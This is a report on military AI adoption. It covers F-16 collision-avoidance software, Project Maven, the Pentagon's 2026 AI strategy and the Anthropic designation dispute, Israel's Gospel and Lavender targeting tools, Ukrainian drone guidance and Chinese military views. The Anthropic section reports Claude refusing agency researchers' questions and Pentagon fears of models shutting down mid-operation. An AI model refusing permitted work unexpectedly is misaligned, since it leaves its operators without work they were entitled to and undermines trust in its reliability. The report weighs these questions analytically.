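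Pilots also disliked the idea of a computer taking the controls. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, said they changed their minds within weeks of its introduction (Kamlet, 2016, *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*).

By Hobbs and Li's count, the software has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since 2014, or about 1.4 pilots a year. At that rate, it would have saved some 14 lives during a halt of about ten years. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the Air Force would have needed time to equip its aircraft and, according to Asia Times, early versions had problems with their data. Two of the known deaths were in 2001, when a test pilot and a photographer died after their F-16 hit the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who later commanded the pilot's squadron, said the system could have saved them.

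The time spent on testing was more useful. By 2010 the software had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the trials were independent, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 550 with 95 per cent confidence. Testers also had to show that the system would not annoy pilots into switching it off. They flew towards the ground at many angles and found that pilots did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Engineers therefore set the software to act when the pilot had less than a second left to react.

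Their written requirements set three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists rules that put these aims into practice, including that the pilot must be able to interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system off, that the system must not act during landing or refuelling, and that it must record every activation. Few AI projects in this field have aims as easy to check.

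The first F-16s received the software in September 2014, and it saved a pilot that November. Two other F-16 pilots died in November and December when their aircraft hit the ground. Counting later rescues depends partly on judgment, since nobody can be sure what a pilot would have done without the software. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the Air Force's safety centre counted three rescues in F-22s, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was certain of only one.

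Good evidence also sped up the next step. The F-35 received the software seven years earlier than planned, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. A version that also prevents collisions between aircraft has been delayed. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, showed in 2017 that it worked, but the aircraft lacked a suitable data link to exchange their positions. The Pentagon had estimated that this version would save eight pilots and 18 aircraft by 2040, and the delay, like the halt of the 1990s, did not improve safety.

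### Project Maven

Project Maven followed years of complaints from defence leaders about how far the armed forces lagged behind commercial AI (Allen, 2017). Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up the Maven team in April 2017 to find useful images in more drone video than analysts could watch. Congress funded it within two months, and its first software went to the Middle East that December, as Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports. The software labelled people, vehicles and buildings in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone.

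The software performed poorly at first, identifying objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, according to a press report reprinted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). IBTimes UK reported that accuracy rose to 80 per cent after several updates. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, said the team had trained the software on thousands of hours of video from other places. The new area had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that did not appear in the training video, so the engineers had to refine the software in the first five days (UAS Vision).

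The Maven team therefore used its software under untested conditions, but it looked for mistakes at once and corrected them. The risk was reasonable while analysts were watching the same video and could ignore a wrong label. The danger grew when the armed forces gave Maven other work. In later tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, people still identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven.

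The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how the team had supervised its contractors. The team had followed the rules, according to MeriTalk, but had never written down how it did the work. A small team can move quickly this way, but its successors won't know how it worked. The inspector general warned that supervision could lapse as the programme grew and staff left, and asked the team to document its methods before handing the project to a permanent owner.

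Maven has since become the targeting and planning system that Central Command used before the strike on the school in Minab. More than 100,000 people now use Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Officials say it helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. A licence of 1 October opened the system to every Marine command, including the reserves, where previously only selected units had access (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Evidence that software can label a truck in a video doesn't show that it helps a general choose targets, so each new use needed its own trial.

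### Delays that tested nothing

Much of the Pentagon's slowness with AI resembles the halt of the 1990s more than the 103 test flights. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon lacked a complete inventory of its AI projects and had trouble finding usable data and trained staff. At the end of 2023 it found that the Pentagon had still not fully defined who belonged to its AI workforce. These gaps did not protect troops from faulty systems and probably put them at greater risk, because an office that doesn't know which AI it owns can't tell users when a program needs correcting.

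GAO also found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. The Air Force has written its own guidebook, but Courtney points out that program offices may ignore it because it is informal. Without common rules, each office has to learn for itself what to demand from a supplier, such as the right to inspect training data.

Network approvals are a harder case because they do test a program's security, and a program that leaks battle plans could get people killed. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three services. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it can reach 18 months (ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026)). The Army's process can take even longer because a program approved for an office network needs another assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

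A second assessment makes sense if the field network has different weaknesses, but not if it only repeats the first. Suppose assessors need ten working days to examine a program, but the office takes 120 days to reply because of a queue. Hiring more assessors or accepting another service's results could remove most of the wait without shortening the examination. Skipping the examination would save only ten more days and lose all the evidence it would produce. The public figures give total waiting times, not the time spent on assessment, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay is useful.

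### The case for speed

In his strategy memo of 9 January 2026, published by the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, Hegseth called military AI a race that would last for the foreseeable future. He thinks the side that learns fastest will win, so a force gains more by giving software to troops, hearing their complaints within days and updating it than by trying to perfect it beforehand. He also thinks two decades of data from real operations give the United States an advantage that no rival can copy, but that offices keep the data where engineers can't use it.

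He also argues that commercial models improve so quickly that a model which spends a year in approval is worse than the one a civilian can use at home. If newer models make fewer mistakes, the delay leaves troops with a less reliable tool. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said he would treat slow approvals, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

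Delay can put people at risk. The commander of Air Force special operations, Michael Conley, says that moving intelligence to a cockpit used to take 20 to 30 minutes, and that nine people with AI tools now do it in two or three seconds. He says this saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days of the war with Iran (Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026)). He did not say how many, and he was praising his own team, but the claim is plausible because pilots who know sooner about a missile battery can fly around it.

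Harvard students defending the administration's strategy in a debate made the strategic version of this argument, saying that falling behind a rival was the greatest danger and that an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. Their opponents replied that speed alone doesn't produce security, because a force also needs rules, authority and supplies to use what it fields (Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*).

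The history of ground-collision avoidance supports the officials' case for speed. Pilots died while working software sat unused, and nobody had to formally approve the delay. But pilots came to trust the system because engineers had spent years making sure it would not interfere with them. The case for speed is much stronger against queues, duplicated paperwork and bad statistics than against the tests themselves.

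### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's memo orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. It names seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for battle management, a competition to develop new tactics with AI, and an effort to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project has one accountable leader, and its intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months. Five of the memo's provisions are the most relevant to how cautiously the Pentagon adopts AI.

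**Speed metrics.** Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast the projects deploy AI and to report monthly. The office must also rank other AI efforts by speed and impact, and officials will decide which tools to fund mainly by usage and "mission impact." Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that this rewards adoption instead of reliability. They overstate the point slightly, since a good measure of mission impact would include mistakes. But the memo doesn't define the term, and users and days are easier to count. Leaders who are compared every month will probably work on the numbers that are easy to improve, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did with their exam scores.

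The Pentagon requires vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a primary criterion for buying models. Approval takes three to six months, so the Pentagon would have to remove most of the wait, start before the public release, or miss its target. Starting early would be the safest option, since a company could give testers a model while still preparing the release. Faster approval would also help if a new version fixed a security hole. The risk is that 30 days also becomes the limit for testing, whatever the model is for.

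Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring. Much of the Pentagon's specific guidance on AI is policy rather than law, including its manual on testing AI and Directive 3000.09. The directive has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth did not say whether the board could bypass it. The SUBSAFE programme separated the manager responsible for a submarine's schedule from the engineers who could excuse it from a rule. By contrast, the official in charge of speeding up AI also runs the board that grants the waivers, and Hegseth did not require it to publish them.

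Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This moves the decision about limits from suppliers to the Pentagon. Commanders have a fair claim to that decision because, unlike companies, they answer to elected leaders. But the law sets only a minimum, and the new board can waive many of the stricter rules that the Pentagon adds. Together, the contract language and the board's waiver power leave fewer people outside the chain of command who can refuse a military use of AI.

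Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what the people responsible for it intend. His claim can be true of one tool and false of another. Suppose a planning tool would save two soldiers a month but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50. A month of tests certain to find the fault would, on average, save five lives and lose two to the delay. For a tool that summarises meetings, the same month would probably waste time. Hegseth made a single judgement in advance for every tool.

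Parts of the memo fit cautious adoption. Hegseth wants continuous experiments in the field, quick feedback from operators and designs that let engineers replace one component without rebuilding the rest. These measures help a force correct its mistakes. The memo mostly leaves out what evidence a force should have before the first use.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon carried out Hegseth's order fastest in office software. In December 2025 he announced GenAI.mil, a website that gave Pentagon staff a version of Google's Gemini, and the next month he said xAI's Grok would join it. Stanley later said the site had also added OpenAI tools. The Pentagon aims to reach three million military and civilian staff at every level of secrecy.

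This is a sensible way to learn when the task is drafting letters or searching regulations, because users can spot and discard most bad answers. It becomes riskier when an officer uses the same website to summarise intelligence on a target and has no time to read the originals. Counting users would not distinguish the two cases, so the Pentagon would learn more by having people regularly check a sample of answers for errors, sorted by type of task.

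### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, allowing the Pentagon to exclude its products.

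In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

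The first law concerns an "adversary" that might compromise a system, while the second covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). The appeals court's majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. It also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand did not change the result. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

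The majority accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its model for government users after deployment, although the court noted that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

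Hegseth's fear that a model might refuse an order during a rescue is a legitimate concern about reliability, and such a model needs testing before anyone depends on it. But this fear is hard to reconcile with his January claim that moving too slowly is worse than imperfect alignment, since an unexpected refusal is one kind of imperfect alignment. In this dispute the Pentagon was strict about the risk that a model would do too little, and Anthropic about the risk that it would do too much. The court ruled on whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable under the statute, not on whether Claude or any rival model was fit to control a weapon.

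Harvard's debaters also disagreed on the principle. One side argued that an AI company shouldn't be able to veto how its product is used, because makers of rifles and artillery can't. The other agreed that companies should not write the laws of war into their models, but said the armed forces then had to do it themselves, through purchasing requirements or direct control. The second position seems right, and it makes the Pentagon's own testing rules more important.

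The designation is still in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026), and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

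### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September applies the January approach to weapons. Besides the ten-day limit on legal reviews, it gives every approval step an owner and a deadline. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone defences. ExecutiveGov lists no similar duty for an official who approves a request. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hold up protection against drones (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

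Several of these changes remove delays that served no testing purpose. A service may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless something important has changed, and officials must use test results that another service already has. Officials have 30 days to set up a single process for network approvals, and approvals should take days or weeks for systems that testers have already examined. The threat is also pressing, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases.

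Under the memo, officials must also issue interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, while others finish the longer documents. This can be prudent if the approval expires and someone monitors the results. Recording refusals may also change how officials judge doubtful cases, because a refusal now produces a document that reaches senior leaders within weeks, while a bad approval may cause no visible trouble for years. Recording bad approvals as well would give Hegseth a fairer account of the risks and show whether the officials who approve quickly also judge correctly.

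Hegseth also wrote that buying or delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it "lawfully and safely", with the right people, training and permissions. The Army drew a similar lesson from Patriot. The standard would be stronger if the monthly speed reports counted only systems that met it.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Biden administration had also tried to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had reportedly delivered hundreds. Despite the deadline, the Pentagon still lacked the factories, reliable designs and trained crews that the plan needed.

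Project Agincourt is a larger attempt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed drones. In a memo of 30 November they set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and promised to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They also told the services to create career fields for robotics. These could address the shortage of skilled people more directly than any waiver, though training experts takes longer than a year.

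Trump can create the command if he notifies Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and new budget and buying powers may need a law. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation Hegseth could delegate his existing authority. The Senate committee's draft defence act would set up a similar command with its own authority for operational testing, according to National Law Review. This would bring testers closer to the troops who use the drones, but the command responsible for spreading autonomous weapons would also judge whether they worked. After its cuts, the Pentagon's independent test office would have fewer people to check the results.

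In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser promised that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The Pentagon would use the results of competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones to buy in quantity and which to drop. MeriTalk reports that they gave no date for the start of operational testing. The promise is a good answer to the inflated readiness ratings of Future Combat Systems. Its value depends on how much of the evidence comes from exercises, because a fault discovered in combat may already have killed someone.

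### The safeguards that remain

The board can't waive an act of Congress. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, signed three weeks before Hegseth's memo, required a policy within 180 days on the security of AI systems, covering threats such as tampering with a model or tricking it through its instructions. According to Courtney, the act also required a team, by June 2026, to develop standards for the performance, testing, security and ethical use of AI models. The laws on operational testing of major weapons also still apply. But Congress left the Pentagon to write most of the details, and Courtney notes that neither the act nor the memo specifies how each service should carry out its duties.

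Pentagon officials have also added their own safeguards. An instruction that took effect on 8 September encourages developers to write software with AI, but requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to functions critical for safety or security. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and remain accountable for it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that they must also record which models and significant datasets they used. Owners of an AI tool must check that it meets its performance benchmarks before fielding it, and must monitor it in use.

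The Pentagon set these requirements even though it wants models within 30 days, so its leaders have not given up on checking software. The requirements may be easier to follow for code than for targeting, because a reviewer can run a changed program before anyone uses it. But the amount of code could grow faster than the number of people able to review it. The instruction is a Pentagon rule, not a law, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it to speed up a project.

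## Military AI in Israel, Ukraine and China

American commanders have mostly fought far from home and have often chosen when to start. The armed forces of Israel, Ukraine and China have worked under different conditions. Israel already had mature targeting software when Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. Ukraine has been developing armed drones under invasion since 2022. China has fought no major war since 1979, and its army answers to the Communist Party.

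### Gospel and Lavender

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two programs to find targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps build profiles of people, according to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts had once found 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the software produced 100 a day, according to a Washington Post investigation that NZ Herald republished. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

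Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how Lavender probably works. Developers give the program data on known militants, and it scores the rest of the population by how closely each person resembles them. Being in a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phone or address can raise a person's score. Officers then decide how high a score makes someone a potential target. Much of this explanation comes from a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, but could not document when or where the IDF used the tool.

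The most serious claims come from the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), whose article *‘Lavender’* in the magazine +972 quotes six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database has archived the text. The IDF answered the main claims in an official explanation (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026.

| Claim | Who supports it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel suggests objects for analysts to examine | The IDF itself | Agrees |
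| Software scores people by their likeness to known militants | An officer's lecture and unnamed officers | Calls Lavender a database |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| Lavender was wrong about one person in ten | Unnamed officers | Gives no figure |
| Some checks took 20 seconds | One unnamed officer | Says an analyst always examines the evidence independently |
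| A strike on a junior militant could endanger up to 20 civilians | The New York Times, from documents and interviews | Says it changed its rules but obeyed the law |

### The one-in-ten error rate

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff tested Lavender about two weeks into the war. They checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

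This was a real test, done before the system was used more widely. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true error rate somewhere between 7 and 14 per cent. But the test covered only the score threshold in use at the time, and one officer said that on days with too few targets his colleagues attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 5 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people are not militants, and 16 per cent of the next 17,000 are not. The average error rate is still about 10 per cent, but about one in six of the people added by lowering the threshold would be wrongly identified.

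The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. A checker who used the same loose definition would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. Another officer said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a relative or someone else, so the program could identify a militant correctly and the bomb could still hit the wrong person.

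*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it. According to the sources, the IDF measured the program's errors and accepted them. One officer defended this by saying that analysts had no time to investigate every junior militant. Another trusted the statistics more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument deserves some weight, since anger can distort judgment, but the software did not remove anger from decisions about how many targets to attack and how many civilians to risk.

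### Twenty seconds or five hours

The officer who spoke of 20 seconds said he only listened to a voice to confirm that the target was a man. The Post's sources gave longer times, from three minutes to five hours. They also said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, cut this to one at the start of the war, and sometimes accepted none. One of them likewise said that the target's sex was sometimes the only check. This supports Abraham's account, although the two reports could share some unnamed sources.

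Checking time affects how many targets a force can process. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five hours each, the same list would take 185,000 hours, or 77 eight-hour shifts for each of the roughly 300 soldiers who, according to the Post, staffed the target centre early in the war. The army could not have checked the whole list thoroughly in the first weeks, so it had to attack fewer people, find more analysts or check less.

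Senior officers also had trouble judging the evidence. A former official told the Post that the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Two former commanders said that Unit 8200's focus on technology had weakened a custom that let junior analysts take warnings straight to the top, and that this helped Hamas achieve surprise. They may have wanted to blame a successor's reforms for a wider failure, but the custom served much the same purpose as the carrier sailor's right to stop flight operations.

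### Casualty limits after October 2023

The evidence for looser casualty limits is stronger than the evidence about Lavender's error rate. The New York Times based its findings on dozens of military documents and more than 100 interviews, including with over 25 people involved in approving strikes, according to Ynetnews. The Times reported that officers could risk up to 20 civilians in one strike, and that on a few occasions the high command approved strikes that put as many as 100 at risk. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, said the accepted figure in 2014 was one civilian for a senior militant. According to JTA, the IDF told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful methods. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

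The army also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger, Country News reports. That limit had capped total harm, which per-strike limits do not, and the army dropped it just as the number of targets rose.

Senior approval did not prevent large losses either. On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed several occupied buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill one Hamas commander in a tunnel beneath them. Veterans told the newspaper Haaretz that the decision went to the chief of staff with an estimate that about 100 people would be killed or wounded. One of them later put the deaths at around 250 (Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*). The veterans also said the army had brought in reservists with no intelligence experience to look for minor targets. The strike went through the chain of command as the rules required, and nobody has shown that AI chose the target.

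Software may have made some estimates of civilian harm too low. One soldier told the Post about a program that compared the number of phones in a district with its normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a building's light turned green and its name could go to a commander. In a district that normally has 10,000 residents, 2,000 detected phones would give 20 per cent, but if only half of the people still there had a working phone, the true figure would be 40 per cent. A district-wide figure could also be wrong for a single building, since families sheltering together could fill one while its neighbours stood empty. Human Rights Watch found related data that the army had apparently published by mistake, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census.

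### What the army denies

The IDF denies that either program selects targets autonomously and denies using them to strike unlawfully. Its procedures require an analyst to examine each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and a commander to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately.

The first denial conflicts less with Abraham's account than it seems to, because his sources also describe a person approving every target, though they say the approval had become a "rubber stamp". *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) discusses Mimran and Gal Dahan's argument that such tools are used only at a very preliminary stage, before more careful work. The main disagreement is about how much careful work followed. The IDF has published its rules but no records of how long checks took or how many suggestions analysts rejected, so outsiders cannot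 confirm that staff followed the rules.

If the sources are right, commanders authorised the shortcuts, so these were not the kind of practical drift Snook described over Iraq. The written rules remained strict, but wartime orders allowed less strict practice. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues more harshly that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates the law of war. The IDF rejects such conclusions and says its tools reduce errors.

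Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants later stopped because the army wanted to save bombs, the United States applied pressure, and so many homes had been destroyed that the databases were out of date. None of the sources mentioned a review of the program's mistakes. In August 2026 the army announced its first criminal investigations into troops' conduct in Gaza, after reviewing 150 incidents (KUNC's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old and paramedics* (2026)). Both investigations concern troops who fired on vehicles, so they will probably reveal little about the targeting software.

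### Drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine adopted armed drones quickly because it was short of artillery shells. Many are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video into a vehicle or trench. Pilots often lose the video in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops too low for its radio link or a Russian jammer blocks the signal.

Terminal guidance software steers a drone on its final approach. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The program then looks for the same pattern in each new video frame and steers to keep it centred, so the drone no longer needs a radio link. Because a person has chosen the target, the Pentagon's directive would probably class such a drone as semi-autonomous. But smoke, trees or poor light can break the lock or shift it to something else, and a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack.

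Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. The next month Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that automatic guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. These are field estimates, not results of controlled trials, and crews may have used the guided drones in easier conditions.

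Ukraine has a short approval process for drones. The defence ministry checks a drone's documents and trial results, then gives it a stock number that allows the state to buy it. Units also get drones from charities, buy directly from manufacturers and rebuild them in their own workshops. Engineers talk to pilots constantly and can change the software within days or weeks. Under a government scheme, units upload video of confirmed hits and earn points to spend on new equipment, so the most effective products attract more orders. This gives Ukraine better evidence of what works than a count of users would. However, because the scheme rewards hits, commanders have little reason to upload video of a drone that struck a Ukrainian vehicle.

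Ukraine's mistakes also tend to do less harm than Israel's. A drone that loses its lock usually crashes in a field, and the crew sends another. When a drone hits the wrong target near the front, the victims may well be Ukrainian soldiers or civilians. Horowitz's general argument about armed forces' incentives is therefore strongest in Ukraine's case.

Full autonomy has come more slowly than Ukrainian officials expected. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital affairs, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step" and might arrive within six months. That October, New Scientist reported the Ukrainian company Saker's claim that its drones had already attacked without an operator. By September 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, troops had used another company's software more than 100 times to let small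 groups of drones coordinate attacks, but a person still authorised them. When Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, no public evidence showed that attacks without human approval were routine.

Technical limits explain much of the continued reliance on drone pilots in Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a program that can recognise a T-72 may be unable to tell which side it belongs to. Both armies also have a simpler way to avoid jamming than automation, which is to use drones that trail a thin optical fibre and stay under the pilot's control until impact. Ukrainian units have adopted whatever hits more targets, and so far that has often left the pilot in charge. There is still pressure to automate further, since Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose its own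 targets.

### Chinese writers on unreliable AI

China's leaders expect AI to play a central part in future wars, but officers and researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have published many doubts about it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles. The articles complain of scarce and badly managed data, weak networks and immature testing. They also express worry that enemies could deceive AI systems and that commanders could not fully trust them.

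The data is poor because China's army has not fought a major war for more than 40 years and so has few combat records on which to train software. Exercises can fill some of the gap, but staff may record what their superiors want to see.

The concern about command is partly political. In the PLA, commanders share authority with political commissars and Party committees, and obedience to the Party comes first. A weapon that acts autonomously fits badly into such a system. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, has argued that AI should carry out plans made by people. This principle may restrain autonomous weapons while encouraging decision-support systems, which let headquarters watch and direct junior officers more closely. The PLA has another reason to want such systems, because for about a decade its own publications have criticised some commanders as unable to judge a situation or make operational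 decisions. Software could help these officers, but they would also be the least able to notice its errors.

Procurement has gone ahead despite the doubts. Another study from Bresnick's centre counted nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the PLA in 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen of that year's PLA tenders mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The army displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. In January 2026 state television showed a test of a drone swarm and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones. The broadcast showed a single success that officials chose to air. Neither it nor the parade gave an error rate or showed how the drones behave under jamming.

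Corruption makes official claims of readiness harder to trust. Li Shangfu, a former head of the PLA's equipment department and later defence minister, lost his Party membership in 2024 over bribery. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, who ran the same department before Li. Even an honest engineer in such a system might hesitate to report that a superior's favoured weapon had failed.

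The articles therefore show that PLA specialists understand the risks, but not that the PLA acts on them. Authors may also stress weaknesses to win money for their own research. China's diplomatic position leaves it plenty of room to develop autonomous weapons. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them partly as weapons that can't be stopped once activated, so a weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the definition.

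### Threat, control, oversight and skill

The level of threat each force faced best explains how quickly it relaxed its limits. Israel raised its casualty thresholds after a surprise attack, and Ukraine shortened its approvals while Russian troops held part of its territory. China was at peace and could debate AI's faults while buying it. But the level of threat doesn't explain why Ukrainian pilots still chose individual targets while some Israeli analysts reportedly accepted names from a list.

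Technical skill explains part of that difference. Israel had years of surveillance data and software that could supply targets faster than people could examine them. Ukraine's cheap drones could not reliably tell friend from foe, so pilots had to. Skill made the Israeli programs more useful without making the army more careful. Feedback probably also contributed, since a Ukrainian pilot usually sees within minutes whether the drone hit the right vehicle, while an Israeli analyst may never learn of a mistake.

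Civilian oversight had less effect at the time than one might expect in a democracy. Israeli journalists and former soldiers revealed much of what outsiders know about Lavender, but their reports came after the heaviest bombing. Nobody could safely make similar disclosures in China. American investigations of the Minab school strike also came late. Such oversight helps the public judge an armed force more than it restrains commanders in the first weeks of a war.

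Party control is the hardest factor to assess, because only China among the three has it and China has not been at war. It might slow the delegation of decisions to machines, since the Party wants to make those decisions itself. It might also hide faults from the leaders who would have to correct them. A war over Taiwan would put the PLA under the kind of pressure that led Israel to loosen its rules within days. The PLA's published doubts about AI give little indication of which effect would be stronger in such a war.

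## What the cases share and what carries over to AI

Nearly all the armed forces in these cases had written safeguards, and usually somebody had noticed a weakness before it led to deaths. The table shows what happened to each safeguard and warning. The entries on Lavender and the Minab school rest mostly on anonymous sources. China has no entry because its army has no recent combat record.

| Case | Safeguard on paper | Followed, waived or outpaced | Who gave warning | Response to the warning | Whether the fix lasted |
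|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier flight decks | Repeated checks; any sailor may stop work | Followed on deck | Deck crews | Flying stopped | Yes on deck, but maintenance decayed on the Truman by 2025 |
| Submarines after Thresher | Signed records, audits, separate technical authority | Followed, apart from lapses in the 1980s | Auditors | The Navy tightened compliance | Yes |
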